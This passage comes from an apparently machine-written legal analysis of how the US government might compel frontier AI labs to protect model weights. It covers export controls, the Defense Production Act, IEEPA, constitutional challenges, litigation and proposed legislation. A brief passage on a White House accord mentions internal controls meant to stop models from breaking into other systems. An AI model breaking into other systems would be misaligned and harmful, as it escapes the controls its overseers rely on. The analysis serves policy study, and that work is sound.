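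A lab would still have one decent argument that the deemed export rule doesn't cover releasing weights to foreign employees inside the United States. The rule doesn't cover object code, and weights resemble object code more than source code because computers can run them but people can't read them. The government could reply that weights contain what the lab learned at great expense, so releasing them releases the technology itself. A court would probably find the government's argument more persuasive, but no court has had to decide the question.

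In the earlier example, 200 of the lab's 500 researchers are not US citizens. If 80 of those 200 have green cards, a control on weights would affect only the other 120, whereas requiring Top Secret clearances would exclude all 200. The lab could also apply for licences for the 120, and Commerce could exempt them all at once, as it did for Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June.

Until it did, the 120 could not open the weights, and some of them might be the people best able to fix whatever had worried the government. Rozenshtein makes this point about Anthropic and adds that a lasting control would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit abroad. The security benefit is also limited, because a foreign government can bribe or threaten an American engineer too, and export controls would not restrict her access.

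### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the June order, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued, among other claims, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

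Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July. The order had lasted 18 days. No court has decided whether it was legal, so Commerce could send a similar letter to another lab without contradicting a ruling.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill had not become law by mid-November. According to WilmerHale, BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. That is awkward for Commerce, which then acted as if it already had the power. But Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power.

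In November Commerce went ahead without the bill, at least for chips, by issuing a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a datacentre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule can apply to chips already installed if the datacentre later takes on such a customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). BIS claims that its 2023 rules already covered this, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery.

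The rule gives Commerce only limited help in controlling models, because it depends on someone exporting a physical chip and then restricts what the datacentre does with that chip. When a lab serves foreign customers from a server in Virginia, there may be no exported item to restrict.

### Could a licence become a security mandate?

Commerce could attach security conditions to an export licence. If it placed a lab's weights under export controls, it could allow foreign researchers to work on them only if the lab kept the weights on an isolated network, logged everyone who opened them and reported any breach. These conditions would clearly relate to export control, since their purpose would be to stop the weights reaching a foreign state.

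These conditions could protect weights that never left the country, because the deemed export rule applies inside the United States. They would have to cover the copy that the foreign researchers used, which at most labs is the one worth stealing. A facility clearance, by contrast, protects only the copy in the classified room.

Security conditions attached to an export licence bind only labs that need the licence. A lab with no foreign staff and no datacentres abroad could ignore the conditions and leave its weights on an ordinary network. A lab with foreign staff could move them to work that doesn't require a licence. That would be disruptive for most frontier labs, so many would probably accept fairly demanding conditions first. They would be less likely to accept SL5, which could slow their research more than losing some of the staff would.

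A control would also force a lab to adopt some security even if it never applied for a licence. To avoid illegal deemed exports, the lab would have to know who could open the weights and which of them were foreign. If 1,000 employees had access, it would need to check all of them and remove access for some. That should make theft a little harder, but the lab could comply without defending its network against outside hackers.

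The government got much of what it wanted from Anthropic without a formal licence. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, which gave it strong reasons to settle. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the government's voluntary review scheme.

Commerce could use the same method to demand better protection for weights. It would work best on a lab with a popular new model and many foreign customers. It would work less well on a lab willing to go to court, which could sue on the first day and cite BIS's own guidance against the agency.

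A published rule would be safer for the government than another letter. Mondaq suggests that Commerce could put certain models in 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list, so every developer would know which technical features make a model subject to controls. A rule limited to model weights would avoid the argument about remote use.

### The test order under export controls

Export controls are best suited to the demand to keep weights and methods away from foreigners. An is-informed letter could require a licence before the lab showed its weights to a foreign employee or sent them abroad, and it could take effect the same day. The letter could also cover methods, because controlled technology includes intangible information, and explaining a controlled training method to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. This is an advantage over the Defense Production Act, which is poorly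 suited to controlling what people know. But the government would need to specify which methods it meant, and it could not undo what foreign researchers had already learned. Green card holders would keep their access.

The ban on publication is much harder to impose through export controls. The regulations exempt published material, so they would no longer cover a method or a set of weights once the lab had published it. Commerce might try to stop the lab before it published, but it would then face free speech objections as well as the exemption. A lab could even escape a control by releasing its weights to everyone, which would be the worst result for a government worried about theft.

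Commerce would have to rely on licence conditions to get this lab to guard its weights against a foreign state. The lab employs many foreign researchers, so it would have good reason to accept the conditions. They could also require breach reports and inspections, and Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is a modest precedent for the reports. If the lab refused a licence and took its foreign staff off the work, it would not have to meet any of these conditions.

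The lab would have to check each person's citizenship and immigration status. Commerce could ask for more information about foreigners who needed a licence, but it would have no similar reason to vet the Americans.

Export controls could stop the lab from moving its weights to a datacentre abroad, but they would not let Commerce choose among sites in the United States. At most, Commerce could make an approved site a condition of a licence for foreign staff, and the lab might well give up those staff rather than rebuild its datacentres.

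## Constitutional limits: presidential power, speech, property and searches

Whichever law the government used for the test order, the lab could raise four constitutional objections: that the president had no power to issue it, that it restricted speech, that it took property, and that its inspections were unreasonable searches. The first could defeat the whole order, while the other three would mostly affect particular demands or what the government had to pay.

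### Presidential power

The lab would argue that a president can command a private company only under an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorizes this command.

The first half of that argument comes from the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, a national steel strike was hours away. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures, one of which was the Defense Production Act. It called that Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis and relied on the president's general constitutional powers instead. (Congress let the Act's seizure power expire the following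 year.)

The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that even a wartime commander in chief may not seize private property to keep production going, because that is "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Open Casebook reproduces its three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | When the test order would belong here |
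|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum | A court reads the Defense Production Act or another statute as covering the demand |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | No statute covers the demand, and Congress has left the matter alone |
| Shown that it does not want the action | At its "lowest ebb" | A court decides that Congress chose another method and meant to exclude commands |

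The government would cite a statute to place its demand in the first category. If the statute didn't cover the demand, the lab would try to place it in the third. It could argue that Congress had considered the security of AI suppliers in section 1513 and had told the Pentagon to handle it through contracts. The steel companies had stronger evidence, because Congress had voted down a general seizure power in 1947, so the second category seems more likely for the lab's case.

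A lab could still lose in the middle category, where Jackson expected results to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract legal theory (Teaching American History, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought the president's power grows with the gravity of the crisis where Congress has laid down no procedure. An order issued the week after China stole a model would therefore be more likely to survive in court than one issued as a precaution. The lab would answer that foreign spying on American companies is decades old and that Congress has had time to legislate.

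### What the tariff ruling adds

The second half of the lab's argument, that no statute covers the command, depends on how broadly judges read old statutes. The Supreme Court most recently addressed this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the importation of foreign property. President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that they did not authorise tariffs.

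Only three justices, Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, although lawyers often describe this as a major questions ruling. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to show it. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the sections with only three votes are therefore not the opinion of the Court. The justices also disagree about what the doctrine is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions that embrace it in different ways. Gorsuch wants Congress to speak clearly before it hands over any major power, while Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a text in context and accepts "less obvious" clues.

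Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably apply the doctrine to the test order, and they expressly refused to exempt emergency statutes. They ruled more narrowly on foreign affairs. Roberts relied on the Constitution giving the tariff power to Congress alone, and left open how to treat other powers that touch foreign affairs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* reads his opinion in the same limited way. Keeping secrets from foreign spies is much closer to a president's own responsibilities than taxation is.

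The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs or national security cases. The lab could reply that requiring an American company to rebuild its datacentre is domestic regulation even if the reason for it is foreign, as it was for Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

If the doctrine did apply, the test order would get mixed results on Kavanaugh's four factors: whether the power is newly discovered in an old statute, whether earlier administrations read the statute differently, whether the task suits the official doing it, and whether the wording is obscure. He thought the tariffs passed easily, partly because President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 and defended it under the same words in an earlier law. The test order would do worse on novelty, because no president appears to have used Title I of the Defense Production Act to dictate a company's internal security.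 It would do better on expertise, at least if the Pentagon issued it.

Kagan's method may be the greater danger to the government because it needs no special doctrine. She observed that IEEPA combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible actions, and that none of the other 98 raises revenue. A lab could make a similar argument, on a smaller scale, about Title I. Priority, compulsory acceptance and allocation all determine who gets goods and services, and when, but an order to vet engineers does not. The government would have to rely on the word "conditions", which might not persuade justices on either wing of the Court.

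The amount of money at stake slightly favours the government. Roberts cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and an earlier case about cancelling $430 billion in student debt. If security at one lab cost $2 billion (a figure for illustration), that would be less than half a per cent of the student debt. But Roberts also treated as major a case involving "billions of dollars in compliance costs", and the lab would argue that the judge should count the cost for all the labs together.

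### Could IEEPA support a security order?

If the president declared an emergency over foreign theft of AI models, the threat would come from abroad, as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires. The statute authorizes the president to "direct and compel" certain transactions, including "holding" property, so government lawyers could claim a power to direct how an AI lab holds its model weights.

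The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is difficult to apply to an American lab's model weights because it covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A foreign fund with 5% of the lab's shares owns part of the company, but the company owns the weights. The Treasury Department defines "interest" broadly in its sanctions rules, and courts have often accepted that. But a judge would see that if any foreign shareholder were enough, a president could declare an emergency and control most publicly traded American companies.

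A ban on sending weights to foreign buyers or datacentres fits IEEPA much better, because the foreign recipient would acquire an interest in the weights. But it could face a challenge under the Berman Amendment, an exemption that stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech raised this exemption against the June export order, even though Commerce had relied on a different statute.

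IEEPA exempts informational materials, and weights that a lab has published for anyone to download look a good deal like them. Secret weights that a lab runs commercially look more like software, and the Treasury's rules generally exclude export-controlled software from the exemption. In 2020, Trump issued an executive order under IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal courts blocked the restrictions, largely because they probably breached the exemption. The order never took effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

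An order to guard the weights inside the United States would not conflict with the exemption, because nothing would be imported or exported. But such an order would also have the weakest link to foreign property. IEEPA could therefore support very little beyond part of the test order's third demand.

### Speech

To win a free speech claim, a lab must show that its weights or methods are speech, that the order restricts its ability to communicate them, and that the government lacks a good enough reason for the restriction. Whether weights are speech is unsettled. The second requirement distinguishes an order not to publish a file, which restricts communication, from an order to guard it.

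The nearest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled two to one for him. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's ruling is not binding.

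Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a more durable ruling in 2000. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post the same code online. Another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It left a lower court to weigh the government's security reasons, without deciding whether Junger should win.

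Both cases were about code that people read. Nobody reads weights in that way, and the Bernstein panel expressly did not rule on object code, the form that only machines run. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, so a lab that publishes them would have a respectable argument that they are speech. The government could answer with a 2001 ruling by a New York appeals court, which accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a judge's ban on posting it because of what the program did.

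An order to guard model weights barely raises free speech questions, because the lab already keeps the weights secret and does not want thieves to have them. An order to use hardware security keys is similar to a fire code, which a newspaper has to obey even though the money it spends on sprinklers could have paid for reporters. To object on free speech grounds, the lab would need to show that a particular measure prevented it from saying something.

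A ban on publishing restricts speech, most clearly when it covers training methods, which researchers describe in ordinary papers. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court held that the government carries a heavy burden when it asks a court to stop a publication, and that it had not met that burden. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, thought disclosure would have to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to justify an injunction. A paper on cheaper training would rarely do so, because a rival state would need months and a lot of computing power to benefit. The injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* rested on a statute about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

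The government's best modern authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law in April 2024 that would shut TikTok out of American app stores and hosting services unless its Chinese owner sold it. SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* reports that the justices upheld the law without dissent a week after hearing argument. They assumed that the law affected speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive method. The Court also gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions about the danger, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had held that the law would pass even strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.

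The Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok ruling would help the government defend an order to guard model weights, and perhaps a rule keeping them from foreign staff, but it would help less with a ban on publishing papers. The TikTok law regulated a company's ownership and data collection, not what anybody could say. The justices also deferred to Congress, which had debated the threat and voted. Trump's 2020 attempt to restrict the app by executive order had failed in the lower courts, and a lab facing an agency's letter would argue that its case is closer to that one.

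Forcing a company to retrain its model would raise a different and probably stronger objection. Rozenshtein points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A company could build on that case if it were ordered to train its model to express views it rejects, but not if it were ordered to secure the model.

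### Property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The lab would argue that its weights and datacentres are property and that the order takes them without payment. The government would reply that it is only regulating how the lab uses its property and that, if the regulation goes too far, it owes the lab money.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency planned to publish some of it and use it to assess competitors' products. The law had promised secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978 the law openly allowed the agency to use and disclose the data, so Monsanto had no claim over what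 it chose to submit then.

An order to guard the weights does not take a lab's trade secrets, since it protects the secrecy that makes the weights valuable. Breach reports carry more legal risk. If a lab describes its defences in a report under a promise of confidentiality and an agency then publishes the description, the lab would have a good takings claim under *Monsanto*.

Forced spending is hard to present as a taking. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care, but five of the nine justices thought the takings clause did not apply to a general duty to pay money. If a court did apply the clause, it would weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. For the lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $2 billion security bill is 4% of one year's revenue. The Supreme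 Court has said that even a very large fall in value does not by itself prove a taking, and has cited losses of 75% and more.

Relocation is worse for the lab, because it may have to keep paying for a datacentre where it can no longer train models. The lab could still use the building to serve customers, which would weaken its takings claim, and an old office park may have other uses. The claim would be much stronger if the government took over the site. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the wartime seizure of a coal mine was a taking even though the owners kept running it, and they recovered a little over $2,000.

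A lab would have its strongest takings claim if the government took custody of its model's weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. It also refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that growers received in exchange for giving up their rights. A lab could make the same argument about permission to sell access to its model. The government might argue that copying the weights leaves the lab with the original, but *Monsanto* treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret.

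Even a strong property claim usually leads to compensation rather than an injunction. If Congress has provided a way to obtain compensation, which for most claims means suing in the Court of Federal Claims, judges will generally let the government keep the property while the parties argue about the amount. Inventors under secrecy orders are in a similar position. The steel companies won an injunction despite this rule because the Supreme Court doubted whether owners could recover anything for a seizure that no law had authorised. A lab that wanted to stop the order would therefore argue first that the president lacked the power to issue it, and use the property claim as a fallback.

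### Searches

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights in their private premises, so a lab would object that federal inspectors may not enter without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with a contractor who had refused to admit a workplace safety inspector without a warrant, even though the safety statute expressly authorised inspections. The government would face the same problem if it relied on the inspection power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

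One argument for inspecting AI labs without a warrant is that AI is a closely regulated industry. Inspectors in such industries need no warrant if a statute limits when they come and what they look at. The Supreme Court has put only four industries in that group: alcohol, guns, mining and scrapyards. In 2015 it refused to add hotels, which cities have licensed and regulated for generations. Frontier labs have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels do.

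The better option is to get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. The agency need only show a judge that it chose the lab under a reasonable, neutral plan, such as a schedule for visiting every company above a computing threshold. For records, the agency can use a subpoena, which the lab may challenge before complying. Officials could also enter without a warrant in an emergency, for example if they had good reason to think someone was copying the weights at that moment.

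The Fourth Amendment would probably delay inspections of a lab by days. It would be a bigger obstacle if the government wanted to put a permanent monitoring device on the lab's network, since that would collect employees' messages around the clock. Property law adds little protection against inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings.

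Employees might bring privacy claims over the vetting. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected such a claim from contract staff at a NASA laboratory, who objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended questions sent to their references. The government had a stronger position in that case than it would at a private lab because it was managing its own facility.

### How a lawsuit would run

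The lab could sue as soon as it received the order, since the order would bind it directly. Researchers it had to remove could probably sue too, as could a landlord who lost a tenant. Customers would have a harder time showing that the law protects them, although Legion tried. The defendant would be the official carrying out the order, as Sawyer was in 1952, because courts avoid giving orders to the president.

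What the lab may argue depends partly on which law the government used.

| Government action | Limit on judicial review |
|---|---|
| Order under the Defense Production Act | The Act exempts regulations from the usual rulemaking procedure, but not from review in court |
| Export control letter | Congress ruled out ordinary review of agency decisions. The lab must show that Commerce broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers |
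| Exclusion under the 2018 supply-chain law | The case goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Anthropic's did |
| Refusal of a security clearance | Courts almost never reconsider the decision itself |

The export row matters most. When ordinary judicial review is unavailable, a party can still claim that an agency has exceeded its powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court likened such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. A lab might therefore lose even with a good argument that remote use isn't an export.

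The lab would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which can last up to two weeks, and then for a preliminary injunction to suspend the government's order during the case. The judge would consider whether the lab was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and where fairness and the public interest lay. To show such harm, the lab would point to the demands that are hardest to reverse, such as dismissing researchers. Its case would be weak on the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, mainly because it accepted the admirals' account of what training required.

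The government could support its account by showing a judge classified evidence that the lab's lawyers never see, and can sometimes keep evidence out of the case altogether by claiming that it contains state secrets. But in 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case without relying on the classified material the government had submitted. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because the agency administers it. They will probably defer to the government on how dangerous a theft would be, but decide for themselves what a statutory term such as "allocate" means.

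A lab that won in the first court might still have to comply while the government appealed. The judge in the steel case blocked the seizure after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case, 55 days after Truman's order. The tariff litigation took longer. Trump announced the broadest tariffs in April 2025, and importers kept paying them through more than ten months of litigation. If SL5 takes about a year, as Dean estimated, a lab that complied under protest for more than ten months would have done most of the work before it learned whether it had to.

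A company that challenges a government order in court may never reach a judgment. Refusing to comply while the case continues risks prosecution, and complying uses up the money and time that the lawsuit was meant to save. A lab also has reason to settle because it has other business with the government, including export licences and perhaps a stock market listing. Officials have reason to settle too, since a ruling against them would set a precedent that every other lab could use. TikTok and the government, for example, asked to pause the company's challenge to a Trump order requiring its sale so that they could negotiate. If the government withdraws an order, as it did in June with its order to Anthropic, a judge will often find nothing left to decide.

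## Political limits and the case for a new statute

Officials do not have to use a power just because a court would uphold it. The Defense Production Act and the export control rules allow the government to act but do not require it to, and courts almost never force an agency to use a discretionary power. In 2026 the Trump administration mostly preferred voluntary arrangements with the labs, and none of the published arrangements commits a lab to protecting its model weights to a particular standard.

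### Why officials might hold back

A president who issued the test order would immediately face slower research at the lab, foreign staff looking for other jobs, and complaints from the lab's executives. If the order worked, nobody would see the theft it had prevented. Officials also need the labs' goodwill, because the military uses their models.

The administration's main order on AI security shows how much industry opinion can matter. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the event because he disliked parts of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected (PBS, *Trump signs executive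 order*).

This reluctance can disappear quickly. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. But officials in a hurry pick the power that works fastest, and the one they used that June restricted who could use the models without addressing how well the company guarded the weights.

### Executive Order 14409

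The White House order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits.

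That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send its June letter to Anthropic without contradicting the order.

The order does not contain the word "weights". Its closest provisions are a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and a condition that the government's access to covered models be subject to suitable cybersecurity and insider-threat protections. The condition is sensible, because spies could also steal a government copy. But it covers only the period of government access and sets no requirements for how the lab guards its own copy.

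HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, since a lab that stays out risks a sudden export order. It also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. Officials could use the same pressure to get better security, but a lab would struggle to know how much was enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four things:

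- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and stop them breaking into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems

The accord's controls cover what a model might do to others, and the published terms do not mention theft of the model. An auditor could still examine the security of the model's weights, since none of the company's controls apply to a stolen model. But the government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

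The signatories accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Trump's other recent actions have not added any security duties. In an order signed the same day, he told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. A report on risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027.

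### Should the rules be binding?

A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president lacked the authority to make labs submit their models for review. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act as sources of that authority, and thought the Defense Production Act an unlikely one too. In their view, Title VII of that Act is a "potpourri" of provisions that help the government run the rest of the Act, and demanding a whole model goes beyond collecting information about industry.

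Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test period instead. Labs would give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If the center found a serious danger, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Ball and Frazier expect labs to agree because nobody wants to be blamed for an attack that a test would have predicted, and because cooperation may prevent compulsory rules.

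The incentive argument works less well for theft. A lab wants to keep its weights, but if they are stolen it loses only its own business, while the country may face a stronger adversary for years. A lab that pays for SL4 while its rivals stay at SL2 also falls behind them. A binding rule would at least slow every lab at the same time.

Some developers want binding rules as well. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an open letter for regulation that could block unsafe releases. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gives a more commercial reason. He wants "clear rules of the road" for developers and protection against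 catastrophe, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

Critics worry about who would write and enforce those rules. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said an earlier bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). She worries that large companies would accept a weak national law to escape stronger state ones.

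Others fear favouritism. In November Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and five Democratic senators said Americans deserved to know why he had intervened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions on chip exports. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that drew much of the criticism. Whatever the inquiry finds, the risk of favouritism matters for AI security because several bills would give the Commerce Secretary power over individual labs. An official who could order one lab to rebuild its datacentres and leave its competitor alone could seriously harm the first or greatly benefit the second.

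### How other industries got security rules

The government has tried to impose security on private companies before, with very different results.

| Industry | Legal basis | What the agency required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines, 2021 | The transportation security law of 2001, which allows emergency directives | Incident reports, then specific cyber defences | Operators complied, and the agency renewed and revised its directives |
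| Drinking water, 2023 | A new reading of old rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act | State inspectors to check cybersecurity | A court suspended the memorandum and the agency withdrew it |
| Chemical plants, 2007 to 2023 | A law written for plant security, with an expiry date | Security plans, inspections and staff vetting | The programme ended when Congress let the law expire |

In May 2021, criminals using ransomware forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast. About three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered the most important pipeline operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents within 12 hours. A further directive in July required them to adopt specific technical defences.

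TSA could move this fast because Congress had expressly allowed it to issue security directives without public comment when it must act immediately. Under the same law, a directive lasts only 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

Operators complained that some of the July requirements were too rigid for industrial equipment. In 2022 TSA rewrote them to specify results, such as keeping office networks separate from the systems that run the pipeline, and let each company propose how to achieve them.

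The Environmental Protection Agency had no comparable power over water systems. In March 2023 it told states in a memorandum that their existing inspections of water systems had to cover cybersecurity. It argued that the rules already required inspectors to look at equipment and operations, and that computers now ran the equipment. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had created a new duty without public comment and without authority from Congress, which in 2018 had told larger water systems to assess their own cyber risks. The Eighth Circuit suspended the memorandum in July, and the agency withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether it was lawful.

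A security order to an AI lab under Title I of the Defense Production Act would resemble the water memorandum more than the pipeline directives, because the agency would again be reading a new duty into general statutory language.

The chemical programme is the closest match for the test order. Congress authorised it in 2006 because terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a plant. The Department of Homeland Security sorted plants by risk, and about 3,200 of them had to write security plans that met its standards, which covered computer systems as well as fences and locks. Plants also had to check the backgrounds of people with access to sensitive areas, and the department compared their names with the government's terrorist watchlist. The law required the department to judge plans by their results, and barred it from rejecting one merely because it lacked a particular measure.

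That law clearly covered plant security, and no lawsuit had stopped it, but it was due to expire on 28 July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage, and the law lapsed. Inspectors could no longer require entry, and the watchlist checks, which had covered about 9,000 names a month, stopped.

Explicit authority matters a great deal because it helps the government act quickly and defend its actions in court, but it protects nothing after it expires. A weight-security law that expired soon after passage would have the same weakness as the Defense Production Act, and foreign spies could plan around the expiration date.

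### What a statute for weights would need

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It mainly addresses catastrophic accidents and misuse, but it includes a duty to protect model weights, so it is a useful draft to improve on.

#### Covered firms

The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties begin with "large" developers, which over the previous three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test makes sense for weight security because it covers the companies whose weights cost the most to reproduce.

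But the bill covers only developers. The lab in the test order trains partly in rented datacentres, and the bill would impose no duties on a datacentre owner that has never trained a frontier model. A better statute would cover anyone who stores frontier weights.

#### A standard

A large developer would have to write, follow and publish a safety framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

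It is unclear how demanding those requirements could be. A lab might argue that the Under Secretary can decide only which topics a framework must address. The government could reply that a "minimum requirement" for protecting weights must mean a minimum level of protection, and that the lab has to carry out its framework as well as write it. The government probably has the better reading, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow". An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could also satisfy the bill with very weak rules.

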